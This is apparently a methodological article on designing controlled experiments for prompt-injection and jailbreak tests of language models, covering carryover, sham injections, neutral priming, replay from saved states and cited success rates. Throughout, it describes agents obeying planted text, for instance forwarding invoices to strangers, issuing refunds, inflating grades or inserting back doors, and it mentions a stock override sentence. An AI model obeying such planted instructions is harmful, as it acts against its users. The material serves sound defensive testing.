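Suppose a tester compares two attacks, A and B, in this way. In a fresh conversation, A succeeds 30% of the time and B succeeds 20% of the time (invented figures).

| Order | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 30% | B: 4% |
| B, then A | B: 20% | A: 26% |

Averaged over both positions, A succeeds 28% of the time and B 12%. The apparent difference is 16 points, although the true difference in a fresh conversation is 10. In this example, exposure to A makes the model much more resistant and lowers the next attack's success rate by 16 points, while exposure to B lowers it by only 4. Equal reductions would cancel out, but here half the gap between them, 6 points, is added to the estimated difference.

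You cannot tell from the four rates that this happened. The same rates would result if there were no carryover, A were 16 points better, every attack lost 10 points in second place (a period effect), and the conversations that began with B were 6 points more susceptible on average (a sequence effect). They would also result if A held up better than B late in a conversation, whatever came first. B is in second place only when A has preceded it, so "B after A" and "B in second place" describe the same runs. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* makes the overlap explicit. It codes carryover as 1 when the control treatment falls in the second period and 0 otherwise, which is also how an analyst would code a treatment that works differently in the second period.

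A sequence effect is the easiest of these to rule out with language models. Every conversation starts from the same model and the same text, so two large groups of conversations assigned at random should be equally susceptible. Separating carryover from a period effect requires additional conversations in which B comes second, after something harmless.

Drug trials often deal with carryover by leaving a washout period between treatments, long enough for the first drug to leave the body. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* advises preventing carryover through the study's design where possible, because that is simpler than modelling it and needs fewer assumptions. Some fields can't prevent it. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) point out in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* that programmers who have learned a technique in the first half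 of an experiment can't unlearn it for the second. They reviewed 67 crossover experiments and found that only about 3% included carryover in the statistical model. *Recommendations for a Complete Reporting of Statistical Methods in Veterinary Pharmacology* warns that if the carryover is unequal, researchers may even have to discard the second period's data.

A conversation with a language model has no washout period. Waiting an hour changes nothing, because the software sends the same earlier messages again. Small talk between two attacks adds to the context without removing the first attack. The remedy is a new conversation, which requires little beyond sending the setup again. In the example above, using only the first trials gives the right answer, 30% against 20%.

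### One trial per conversation or many

*MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024), which presents software for experiments on language models, reports the same test run both ways on three models of the time. The models completed sentences about people with made-up names, and the researchers counted feminine pronouns. English speakers tend to treat names that end in an open syllable, like Corla, as female and names like Corlak as male. The table gives the share of feminine pronouns for each kind of name.

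| Model | Many trials per conversation | One trial per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% and 34% (30 points apart) | 68% and 8% (60 points) |
| Llama-2 7B | 38% and 11% (27 points) | 63% and 12% (51 points) |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 42% and 21% (21 points) | 36% and 7% (29 points) |

All three models distinguished the names more sharply when each sentence had its own conversation. Carryover is a plausible reason, since a model that has just written several sentences about women may keep doing so whatever the next name sounds like. However, Duan and colleagues also changed where the instructions appeared. Each long conversation included them only once, in an opening exchange that told the model the items were unrelated, while the short conversations included them with every sentence. GPT-3.5's doubled effect therefore reflects both changes, and the experiment can't separate their contributions.

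For injection tests, one trial per conversation is the sensible default. Many trials in one conversation make sense when the experiment is meant to include the effect of earlier attempts, as with a dishonest employee who keeps trying until something works. The tester should then count the whole conversation as one run, and count it as a success if at least one attack works within a fixed number of attempts.

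### What a balanced Latin square can fix

When several trials have to share a conversation, perhaps because preparing the agent's environment takes an hour, experimenters can vary the order across conversations with a balanced Latin square. Across the full set of orders, every trial appears once in each position and comes immediately before every other trial exactly once. For four attacks, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB do this. An odd number of trials needs twice as many orders as trials.

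*StochasT* (Qing, Mao and Gong, 2026) applied the method to models that answer questions about images. It padded odd-length conversations with an unscored request to describe the image. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 57.3% of the questions correctly when averaged over all orders, but only 38.5% correctly in every order. A test with a single fixed order would not have shown how often a correct answer depended on what came before it.

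The square spreads the effects of position evenly over the trials, but it handles carryover less well because no attack follows itself. Suppose attack A lowers the next attack's score by 12 points and the other attacks have no carryover. B, C and D each follow A in one conversation out of four, so each loses 3 points on average. A loses none, so it looks 3 points stronger relative to the others than it is. Penn State's *15.5*, a lesson in an online statistics course, explains that unequal carryover remains mixed up with treatment differences in a balanced design, and that a strongly balanced design, in which each treatment also follows itself, separates them.

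Even strong balance accounts only for the influence of the immediately preceding trial, but Simhi and colleagues found effects that reached back two or three turns. The simple analysis also assumes that a treatment's carryover is the same whatever follows it, which would be wrong if one refusal made the model more likely to refuse bank transfers but not calendar entries. Qing and colleagues warn against using their method on conversations whose turns depend strongly on one another. Priming turns do, so reordering them would produce a different treatment.

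### When a new chat is not fresh

Opening a new chat clears the context window, but information from earlier runs can get back into it. Some chat products save facts from past conversations and insert them into later ones. If a tester spends the morning attacking such a product, the afternoon's chats may contain notes about the attacks. Colleagues who test from a shared account also share its memory, its saved instructions and any inbox connected to it, so one person's experiment can prime another's.

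Agents also leave traces in their environment. If the email assistant sends an invoice to a stranger in one run, the message stays in the sent folder. In the next run, the assistant may find it and treat the stranger as an established contact. The second attack would then succeed partly because the first did, even though the two runs shared no conversation.

Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, avoided this by using a new container for every run. A container is an isolated software environment that can be deleted and rebuilt. They tested injections that imitate a model's private reasoning, on an agent with access to files and a code repository. The experiment crossed two malicious tasks, two target models, three styles of attack and two kinds of formatting, with 50 runs for each of the 24 combinations, or 1,200 in total. One of the tasks was to insert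 a back door into a project and push the altered code to the repository. If later runs had used the same repository, some would have started with code that an earlier run had already sabotaged.

Testers of a commercial product may be unable to rebuild everything. They can use a separate account for each run, or switch memory off and delete what the agent created. Switching memory off also changes the setup, which matters if real users leave it on. To check for leaks, testers can mention a harmless made-up word in one run and search the later runs for it. They can also repeat the same control conversation throughout the test and see whether its results drift, though drift can also occur because the provider updated the model partway through. Running all the conditions' conversations in a single random order prevents leaks and updates from falling mainly on one condition. If the tester runs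 all the control conversations on Monday and all the attacks on Friday, a change on Wednesday will look like an effect of the attack.

### Length and position

Priming turns lengthen the context regardless of their content. Ten friendly exchanges move the system prompt further from the attack and make the attack a smaller share of the model's input, so an apparent effect of friendliness may be an effect of length. In a very long conversation, the software may cut the attack out before the input reaches the model.

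Results on LongPIBench, the set of long documents with hidden injections, suggest how large the distortion from earlier turns might be. Liu and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist injections. In earlier benchmarks, with contexts of tens to a few hundred tokens, the attack success rate against this model was close to 0%. On LongPIBench's synthetic research papers, an attack combining several standard tricks succeeded 100% of the time.

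That jump can't be attributed to length alone, because the task changed too. An injected request for a high rating from a reviewer calls for the same kind of output as the legitimate request, which may make it easier to obey. Attacks also remained effective at the beginning, middle and end of the documents, so an attacker doesn't need one particular position. This is weaker evidence that position makes no difference, because a better position can't raise the success rate of an attack that already succeeds every time, as several did on the paper reviews with the default model.

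A length effect appears in a tester's data when attack success rises or falls with the number of tokens before the attack, regardless of their content. More friendly turns usually mean more tokens, so the tester needs neutral filler of matching length to separate the effect of friendliness from the effect of length.

### A setup unlike real use

A test can also mislead because its setup is looser or stricter than the one real users have. In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seven tasks from earlier research, such as detecting spam, with 30 system prompts from custom chatbots built on ChatGPT. They combined every setup with the same 185 injected requests and 21 attack wordings. With Llama 3, attacks succeeded 11.86% of the time in the research setups and 32.04% of the time under the real prompts. With the newer GPT-5-mini, the rates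 were 6.62% and 28.3%.

The main experiment has eight cells. The rates below are averages over Llama 3, Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini. "Permitted" requests comply with the providers' usage policies, and "forbidden" requests break them. "Complex" wordings are mostly the elaborate kind used in jailbreaks.

| Injected request and wording | Research setups | Real prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted, simple | 36.84% | 62.34% | 25.5 points |
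| Permitted, complex | 18.04% | 42.74% | 24.7 points |
| Forbidden, simple | 9.60% | 17.36% | 7.8 points |
| Forbidden, complex | 4.68% | 11.21% | 6.5 points |

The real prompts had the higher rate in every row and for each of the three models. Since the requests and wordings were the same, this is good evidence that the setup alone can change the success rate substantially. The setup adds about 25 points when the request is permitted but only about 7 when it is forbidden, probably because the models' safety training blocks many forbidden requests under any system prompt.

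It is less clear which feature of the setup matters. The real prompts were much longer and more varied than the research ones. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to open-endedness, because a chatbot with no fixed topic can easily mistake an injected request for one from its user. In their results, attacks on a virtual-girlfriend chatbot succeeded 63.24% of the time, compared with 5.95% for a spam detector that could answer only "spam" or "not spam".

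The scoring contributes to this gap. An attack counted as successful if the reply was relevant to the injected request and did not refuse it. One such request was for an analysis of electric car sales, which a companion chatbot without restrictions might reasonably provide if its user asked. *The Devil is in the Context* points out that the same instruction can be an injection in one context and a legitimate request in another. In the examples that Cui and colleagues print, the injected text directly follows the user's own message, with nothing to show that somebody else wrote it. Some of the extra successes may therefore have occurred because the model had no way to recognise the request as an attack.

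The "real" setups were also only partly real, because Cui and colleagues, for ethical reasons, tested published system prompts instead of the live chatbots. Live products can be harder to attack. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) tried three existing kinds of attack on ten commercial applications, five times each, and most failed. Two chatbots answered the injected questions, but they were designed to answer questions. These were early products and early attacks, so the result is weak evidence of current success rates, but it does show that attacks do not necessarily succeed more often on real products than in the laboratory.

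Comparing many existing setups will not usually show which feature caused a difference in results. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, reports success rates for individual tasks from 26,220 attack runs without defences. Its tasks differ in how many places an attacker could plant text, but also in difficulty, in which attacks can be used on them and in which models attempted them, so *INFUSE* does not conclude that more places lead to more successes. To find out whether open-endedness matters, a tester should add or remove a restriction on topics in one system prompt and leave everything else unchanged.

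### An attacker who adapts to the replies

In all the examples so far, the tester could write the later turns in advance. If an attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, the later turns depend on earlier outcomes. This is mainly a problem for tests of direct attacks. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) notes that in an indirect injection, the attacker has to put everything into one planted text and cannot respond turn by turn.

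Suppose an attacker makes up to three attempts in each of 1,000 conversations and stops after a success. Half the conversations are easy targets, where every attempt has a 50% chance of working. In the other half the chance is 10%. The first attempt succeeds in 300 conversations, or 30%. The second succeeds in 170 of the remaining 700, or 24%, and the third in about 103 of the remaining 530, or 19%. The success rate falls even though the odds never change within any conversation, because the easy targets tend to drop out early and leave mostly hard ones for the later attempts. A tester might wrongly conclude from these rates that failed attacks make the model more resistant.

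A similar error occurs when the attacker changes tactics in response to the assistant. If the attacker attacks at once when the assistant seems cooperative, but makes more friendly conversation when it does not, the longest priming will occur in the conversations where the assistant was most resistant to begin with. Across all the conversations, friendliness will appear to protect the assistant, even if every friendly turn made the attack slightly more likely to succeed. Adjusting for the assistant's earlier replies doesn't reliably correct this error, because priming may work partly by changing those replies.

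To measure the effect of priming, a tester should choose the number of friendly turns at random before the conversation starts and keep to it whatever the model replies. To measure how dangerous an adaptive attacker is, the tester should treat the attacker's whole strategy as the attack, give every strategy the same number of attempts and compare complete conversations. BrowseSafe++ makes this second kind of comparison between fixed injections and those revised over up to 64 attempts. The gap between them includes the benefit of both extra attempts and learning from replies.

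An attacker can also adapt before the measurement begins. TAIRC's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* describes a 2025 test in which a NIST centre developed new attacks on one set of AgentDojo tasks, then tried them on tasks it had held back. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. Because the tasks were separate, the new attacks could not have succeeded through tuning on the tasks used to measure them. If a tester also finalizes the attack's wording before the final runs, replies in those runs cannot influence it, and the test still reflects an attacker who has had time to learn.

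## Building the control conversations

Once the attack's wording is final, the tester needs control conversations to compare with the test conversation. Each control differs from it only in the factor under study, so any difference in results must come from that factor or from chance.

The table lists six controls for the email assistant, in the order a tester would usually build them. The full test conversation combines the permissive prompt, the earlier invoice forwarding and the planted request.

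| Control | What changes | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | The planted request is gone | The assistant would have sent the invoice anyway |
| No priming | The forwarding turns are gone | The attack works just as well without them |
| Neutral priming | The earlier turns are about meeting times, with the same number of turns and tokens | Any earlier conversation would have helped the attack |
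| Sham injection | A harmless note replaces the planted request | Any unexpected text in that place would have thrown the assistant off |
| Same words, different format | The earlier turns become a transcript inside one message | The content mattered, not its arrangement as turns |
| Plain wording | The planted request loses its urgent or commanding phrases | The request would have worked however it was phrased |

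A tester could stop after the no-attack control if the only claim is that planted text can redirect the assistant. To claim that a history of forwarding invoices helps the attack, the tester needs to run the first three controls, testing each kind of priming both with and without the attack.

### Removing the attack or the priming

Runs without an attack give the base rate and also show whether the agent can do its job. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as agents on 90 cases in which planted text tries to corrupt a task already under way. With no attack and no defence, the agents completed 95.3% of the tasks. The defence CaMeL cut attack success from 17.0% to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of the tasks even with no attack. Much of the fall in attack success may therefore come from the agents rarely finishing anything, including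 what the attacker wants.

The simplest way to build this control is to delete the attack, but that also shortens the text. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) created harmless counterparts for a collection of attack emails by having GPT-4o-mini remove the injected part of each one. The paper told the model not to pad what remained and accepted an empty result if an email contained only the attack. The pairs therefore differ in length as well as content, so a detector tested on them could do fairly well just by flagging the longer emails.

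Deleting the priming can change the attack too. In ContextLure, the planted message might refer to a failed transfer from the earlier conversation. Without that conversation, the message refers to something that never happened, and the attack may fail because it no longer makes sense. The tester can avoid this by writing an attack that doesn't refer to the priming. If the attack depends on the reference, the comparison measures the combined effect of the priming and the reference, and the tester should report it that way.

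### Neutral priming

Neutral priming keeps the number of turns and the length but removes the feature the tester thinks matters. What counts as neutral depends on the claim being tested. To test whether friendliness helps the attack, the neutral turns should do the same work in a cooler tone. To test whether the earlier forwarding helps, they should be just as friendly but about something else.

Models often do worse when a user reveals a task over several turns than when the user states it all at once. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' own earlier replies were partly responsible. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

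This change also made the conversations shorter. The researchers therefore used a subset of 264 conversations to compare the one-word replies with replies that repeated the word until they matched the originals in length. The gains were 0.069 with the short replies and 0.068 with the long ones, so the shorter context does not explain the improvement. A long string of identical words may still have its own effect that happens to be small here.

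In other experiments, length matters a great deal. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) measured how far a model's internal representation of a question moves when worked examples come before it. Random text of the same length produced between 11% and 79% of that movement, calculated from the results for 12 models. A tester can't know in advance where a given model falls in such a range. Random text is also a poor imitation of conversation. Ovcharov notes that it differs from real examples in syntax and mix of tokens, as well as having no meaning. A model that reads ten turns of random text before an attack may behave oddly because the text is gibberish.

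Swapping material between cases avoids this problem. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) studies small coding models that try to repair their own mistakes. Some of its placebos keep the form of the error feedback but remove its content, and others pair a task with the wrong error. A tester could give each test conversation the priming written for another one. Both conditions then contain the same turns across the whole experiment, so they match in length, tone and vocabulary and differ only in the fit between the priming and the attack. This control can't detect the effect of anything all the priming shares, such as general friendliness, because the swapped turns have it too.

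### Sham injections

In the email test, the sham injection might be a note that is as long as the planted request and also addressed to the assistant, but asks it to mention that the office closes early on Friday. If the assistant still sends invoices to outsiders, the attacker's request is not the cause.

Counting how often the assistant obeys the sham is also useful. Suppose it mentions the office hours in 60% of runs but sends the invoice to the stranger in only 5%. It evidently follows instructions in planted text but usually refuses this one. If both rates were 5%, it would be ignoring planted instructions in general. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, but the assistant would need different fixes.

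The sham should keep the attack's grammatical form. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) studied reminders meant to stop models from seeing false patterns. Its control was another reminder of about the same length, which asked only for things like a clear, properly formatted answer. A neutral description of the weather would have controlled only for length. The control reminder produced smaller or inconsistent changes in the model's internal features, so neither the extra length nor the presence of an instruction seems to account for the main result.

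*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a Wharton School study, shows the drawback of omitting a sham. Models graded 144 papers, half by students and half by professional researchers, on a scale from 0 to 10. The control was the paper with no injection. The six treatments placed one of two hidden instructions to award full marks, either a single sentence or a long paragraph, at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. Each model graded each version ten times. The researchers anchored the scoring towards the middle of the scale so that grades had room to rise.

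The injections raised grades by an average of 2.6 percentage points across three frontier models and by nearly 20 points for the smaller GPT-4o mini. The paragraph-long injection had more than twice the effect of the one-sentence injection on the frontier models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini. But besides being longer, it included a stronger claim to authority and a demand for perfect scores on every criterion. Wanjura and colleagues suggest that all of these differences might matter, but their six treatments can't separate the effects.

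A harmless paragraph of the same length would have isolated the effect of length. It might also have lowered the grades, because structure was one of the five grading criteria and an irrelevant paragraph in the middle of an essay weakens its structure. If an essay scored 3 points lower with the harmless paragraph and 2 points higher with the injection than it did originally, the instruction itself would have raised the grade by 5 points.

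### The same words in another place

The Wharton study's comparison of positions is cleaner because the injected words stay the same. On the longer papers, injections at the beginning or middle raised Gemini 3 Pro's grades by more than 10 points, while injections at the end had no effect. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which tested hidden instructions to AI peer reviewers, found that text at the bottom of a paper worked much better on Gemini-3-Flash than text higher up. The models and the injected texts both differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a tester shouldn't assume that the best position for one model is also the best for a related model.

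In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in AgentDojo by adding the same attack text either to a tool's output or to the tool's description. Attackers would normally write different text for each place, but the researchers kept it identical to the byte so that wording couldn't explain any difference in success. The attack succeeded against Gemini-3-Flash 8.8% of the time through the tool's output and 74.6% through its description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. Moving the attack changed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 possible pairs.

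Moving an attack between a tool's description and its output changes when the model reads it, and perhaps whether the model reads it at all, even if the text is identical. The description is in the context before the agent chooses a tool, while the output arrives only if the agent calls that tool.

### The same request in plain wording

Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, changed only the wording of the attack. Their target was Jev, a model that receives a description of a situation and a list of possible actions, then returns a choice and a probability for each action. It writes no text. They rebuilt 510 InjecAgent cases in this format. The possible actions usually included finishing the user's task, calling the last tool again and doing what the attacker wanted.

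The attack had five versions. A0 was the plain request. A1 added a marker of importance, A2 added a stock sentence telling the model to disregard earlier instructions, and A3 added both. A4 put the request in ordinary conversational language. Wu and Lim ran every version of every case five times, along with a clean version with no attack.

| Version | Attacker's action chosen | Rise in its probability over the clean version |
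|---|---|---|
| A0: plain request | 2.0% | 0.043 |
| A1: importance marker | 2.2% | 0.037 |
| A2: override sentence | 0% | 0.011 |
| A3: both | 0% | 0.009 |
| A4: conversational wording | 1.3% | 0.037 |

The override sentence made the attack much weaker, although similar wording had doubled the success rate against GPT-4 in the original InjecAgent experiments. If Wu and Lim had tested only A3, which most resembles a textbook injection, they would have recorded no successes and might have concluded that Jev ignored the attacker, which the results for the plain request contradict.

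A0 to A3 form a small factorial design, so the table also gives the interaction between the two markers. It is about 0.004, which is small compared with the 0.032 drop in probability from the override sentence alone. A4 is harder to interpret because it keeps the names, amounts and goal but changes many other words at once, and any of those changes could have caused the small drop.

The success rates are weak evidence because the successes with these fixed texts came from a single attacker goal, dispatching emergency services. The probabilities are more informative because they changed in many cases where the final choice didn't. With the emergency goal excluded, the override sentence still lowered the attacker's probability by 0.020.

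Wu and Lim used a similar control to test whether an attack works better when it is introduced as relevant. One version introduced the attack as directly related material, and another introduced it with a neutral sentence about additional material. Both had an introduction, so comparing them isolated the effect of claiming direct relevance. That claim raised the attacker's probability by 0.003. They had decided before the analysis that a difference below 0.02 would not matter, so they treated the effect as real but unimportant.

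### The same outcome for different reasons

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues holds more of the situation constant. Within each of its 90 cases, the user's task, the attacker, the location of the planted text and the harmful outcome stay the same, while the reason given in the planted text varies. In one case, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's records authorise a refund of $899.99, but the buyer wants $1,074.99. In the evidence, the buyer may simply demand the larger sum or may support the demand with one of five kinds of false claim, such as an invented rule or a wrong statement of the authorised total. A compound attack combines several reasons.

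Some reasons made no sense in some cases, so the researchers could write all six for only 37 cases. The table gives average success over five models without a defence.

| Reason given | All cases where available | The 37 matched cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bare demand for the outcome | 15.0% | 9.4% |
| False rule | 21.2% | 15.0% |
| False prediction of consequences | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| False limit on the available actions | 19.0% | 17.6% |
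| Misreading of a recorded value | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| False statement of the current facts | 18.6% | 21.8% |
| Several reasons combined | 21.8% | 21.1% |

In the matched cases, where all six reasons were available, a false statement of the facts alone does as well as the compound attack. The compound attack's lead in the middle column is therefore weak evidence that reasons add up. The rate for false rules falls from 21.2% in the middle column to 15.0% in the matched cases, even though the attacks are the same, because the matched cases were harder for that kind of attack. A tester should compare types of attack on the same cases, even if that means discarding more than half of them.

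The results show that a tester can't attribute the compound attack's success to the combination of reasons without also running each reason separately. They don't prove that extra reasons are useless. Picking the best of six reasons after seeing the results makes that reason look more effective than it is, and there were only 37 cases. Each compound attack also had only one wording, while each single reason had up to three.

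### Checking that only one thing changed

Controls often differ from the test conversation in ways nobody intended. The software may insert the current time, list the tools in a different order or drop an old message. The tester should save the exact input sent to the model in each condition and have a program compare the files byte by byte. The files should differ only in the part the tester meant to change.

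Wu and Lim could also check how much their results varied by chance, because the plain request appeared in two of their experiments with byte-identical inputs in all 510 cases. Across three separate runs, the attack raised the attacker's probability by an average of 0.0427, 0.0425 and 0.0428. A difference of 0.003 between two wordings is therefore about ten times the spread between identical runs.

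Counting tokens requires the tokenizer of the model under test, since models divide text differently. Li and colleagues matched the length of their neutral replies to the originals by counting stretches of text between spaces. That works reasonably well for prose, but a line of code can contain many tokens and few spaces. Some of their tasks involved code and database queries, so some of the neutral replies probably still had fewer tokens than the originals.

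No program can reliably confirm that a reworded attack still makes the same request. People should read the versions without knowing the results and check that each one asks for the same act, with the same recipient and amount. Wu and Lim audited their paraphrases in this way before using them. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, people labelled 225 attacks by the kind of reason given, and their labels matched the intended ones for 217. An AI judge had already removed 148 of the 1,491 generated attacks, 101 because the reason did not justify the harmful outcome and 47 because the attack relied on the wrong kind of reason.

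Reviewers should read the whole conversation, not just the attack. In an example from *The Devil is in the Context*, a document contains an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. The agent should not follow it if the user asked for a summary, but should if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. A tester who changed the user's task in this way might record a large increase in attack success even though the agent was only doing what the user asked. Paraphrases can also introduce errors, such as an added condition. An instruction to send an invoice only if the user asks to pay it will have no effect in a test where the user asks for a summary.

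### One message or several turns

Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, tried to separate the effect of what earlier turns contain from the effect of presenting them as turns. They tested jailbreaks on four open models with 50 harmful requests. The models received the final request alone, the whole dialogue pasted into one user message, or the same material as a series of user and assistant turns. The models had not written any of the assistant turns themselves. An attack counted as successful if a judge model rated the reply at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness.

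| Model | Final request alone | Everything in one message | Separate turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120B | 48% | 72% | 90% |
| gpt-oss:20B | 20% | 62% | 100% |
| qwen3-8B | 44% | 94% | 100% |
| llama3.1:70B | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Mean | 37.5% | 73.5% | 97.5% |

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that arranging the content as turns produces the effect, not the content itself. Even at face value, that conclusion depends on the scoring threshold. In the table, adding the content raises the mean by 36 points, and arranging it as turns adds another 24. If only replies with the full score of 5 count, the mean is 9% without the content, 29% with it, and 90% with it arranged as turns, so the content adds 20 points and the arrangement adds 61.

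A bigger problem is how the researchers chose the dialogues. An automated search tried up to 100 dialogues for each request, always as separate turns, and used the scores to guide later attempts. The success rates in the last column are the same as the search's own. The comparison therefore took dialogues that had already succeeded as separate turns and tried them in another format.

An extreme example shows how much this could matter. Suppose every dialogue had a 30% chance of working in each format, independently of the other. With up to 100 attempts, the search would almost always find a dialogue that worked as separate turns, but those dialogues would work only 30% of the time when pasted into one message. The experiment would show a gap of about 70 points between two equally effective formats. Real outcomes in the two formats are surely related, so the true bias is smaller, but we can't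 tell from the table how much of the 24 points it explains.

Another problem is that the column for the final request alone doesn't match the paper's main experiment. Bare harmful requests never succeeded against gpt-oss:120B in that experiment, but the table gives a 48% success rate. For qwen3-8B, the rate was 32.6% in the main experiment and 44% in the table. The rates probably differ because the search also reworded the final message of each dialogue to make a harmful answer more likely. If so, the baseline already includes some of the attack's effect. A proper plain-wording control would have used the original request in all three formats.

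The dialogues typically began with a system message. Pasting a whole dialogue into one user message therefore removed the separate turns and also took away the system message's higher priority. To isolate the effect of the turns, a tester could keep the system message separate and merge only the messages after it.

Separate turns may still matter despite these flaws. They did better than the single message in all four models, as they would if the effect were real. A fairer test would take dialogues found on one model and run them in all three formats on another model not used in the search. Selection would still favour dialogues suited to separate turns, but those dialogues could no longer succeed merely because they had already worked on the model being tested. It would be better still to search with the same number of attempts in each format.

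### Fixed text or fresh optimisation

Holding the attack text fixed across conditions measures how the model's response to that text depends on the condition, while optimising the text afresh in each condition measures how well an attacker can do there. The results can differ widely. Dialogues that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found by searching on the other three models succeeded against gpt-oss:120B 2%, 6% and 24% of the time, compared with 90% when the search ran on gpt-oss:120B itself.

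When the text is fixed, its origin also matters. For example, a tester might optimise one attack in conversations with priming and another in conversations without it, then try both attacks in both conditions.

| Attack text (invented figures) | Without priming | With priming | Effect of priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised without priming | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Optimised with priming | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

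The effect of priming is 5 points for one text and 40 for the other. An attacker who can prime the assistant and adapt the text gains 30 points, from 30% to 60%. All three figures are correct, but the 30-point gain is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to open a fresh conversation for every email when attackers can adapt to that change. To make a claim about how priming affects the model, the tester should report both rows or use a text that nobody tuned to either condition.

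Optimising again for each condition is fair only if every condition gets the same effort. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) adds optimised text to a passage so that a model will rely on the passage when answering. One version uses 150 optimisation steps to target the right answer both when the question is first asked and when it comes up again. The control uses 150 steps to target the first answer alone, so extra computing can't explain a difference between them.

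The number of attempts also needs to match. Zhang and colleagues counted the cases in which at least one attack worked. On average, bare demands succeeded in 22.4 of the 90 cases, and the other five reasons together succeeded in 48.6. But each case had at most three texts with a bare demand and up to 15 with the other reasons. When both groups had three attempts per case, the success rates were 24.8% and 33.3%, a much smaller gap.

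Scores recorded during a search also tend to overstate how well the winning text works. Wu and Lim ran a search that tried 24 further variations of each attack, guided by the probabilities that Jev returned. During the search, the average of the best probabilities for the attacker's action rose by 0.041. When they reran the chosen texts, the gain was 0.035, and the share of cases in which the attack succeeded in at least three of five calls rose from 1.8% to 3.5%. The search had probably chosen some texts because a single call happened to return a high score.

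## Replaying a conversation from a saved point

A control conversation can match the test conversation exactly if the tester writes everything in both. When the model writes some of the earlier turns, two runs of the same test soon differ. For example, the email assistant forwards the invoices without comment in one run, but in another it first asks whether the accountant should have them. If the attack works only in the first run, the tester can't tell whether the attack's wording, the assistant's earlier caution or chance made the difference.

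Testers can avoid this by running the earlier part once, saving it, and starting both versions from the saved copy. The saved conversation, together with the state of its tools and files, is called a frozen prefix.

### Branching from a frozen prefix

Suppose a tester wants to measure the effect of the planted request after the employee has had the assistant forward several invoices. The procedure has five steps:

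1. Run the conversation until just before the assistant opens the message with the planted request.
2. Save the exact messages, the mailbox and other files, and the settings of the model and tools.
3. Make a second version that differs in one respect, here a sham injection in place of the planted request.
4. Continue each version many times, restoring the saved state before every continuation.
5. Compare how often the assistant sends the invoice to the stranger.

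If that happens in 31 of 50 continuations with the attack and 1 of 50 with the sham, the attack raises the rate by 60 percentage points after this history. The effect might differ after another history, so a claim about employees' conversations in general requires many histories and many continuations of each.

A continuation can be as short as one action. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) holds everything before one decision fixed, edits what the model sees at that point, and samples only the next action several times from each version. This saves time, but it can't show whether a suspicious first action leads to a payment later. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for debugging agents, changes a single step and reruns everything after it.

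### What drifts in a full rerun

Many developers debug an agent by changing something and rerunning the whole task, which resamples every decision before the point of interest. In *Repair or Resample*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask whether repairs tested this way fix the failure, which they call causal repair, or avoid it by luck, which they call stochastic repair.

The researchers collected 536 failed runs from teams of agents working on web tasks, then tried to reproduce each failure three times. A complete rerun ended in the same failure 68.0% of the time. When they replayed the recorded run up to a chosen point and let the agents continue from there, the rate was 80.8%. All three attempts reproduced the failure in 41.4% of cases with reruns and 52.4% with replay. Replay still didn't always reproduce the failure because the agents and their tools ran live after the chosen point.

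The SymTrace software replays a conversation without a snapshot of the whole system. It restarts the agents and intercepts each request they make to a model or tool. It returns the recorded answer if the request matches the recorded one, and stops the replay if it doesn't. At the chosen point, SymTrace applies the change under test and lets all further requests through.

### Causes read from a transcript

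Shah's Causal Agent Replay divides the blame for a failed run among the run's steps. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with an embedded demand for a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. It made the decision one step before issuing the refund, but a reader might blame the step that issued it. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs, AI judges asked to name the decisive step were right about 14% of the time in the best result Shah cites.

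Agreement with such labels can also be misleadingly high. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an analysis by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step gave the right answer 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks.

For injections, the cause often seems obvious from the transcript. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assigns one root cause to each of more than 1,300 runs, some of them from AgentDojo. In its illustration, an agent takes an unsafe action after reading an injected tool result, and that result is labelled the root cause. This is usually sensible. But in the invented email test, the success rate was 62% with the attack and 10% without it, so roughly one success in six might have happened anyway, and the transcripts don't show which ones.

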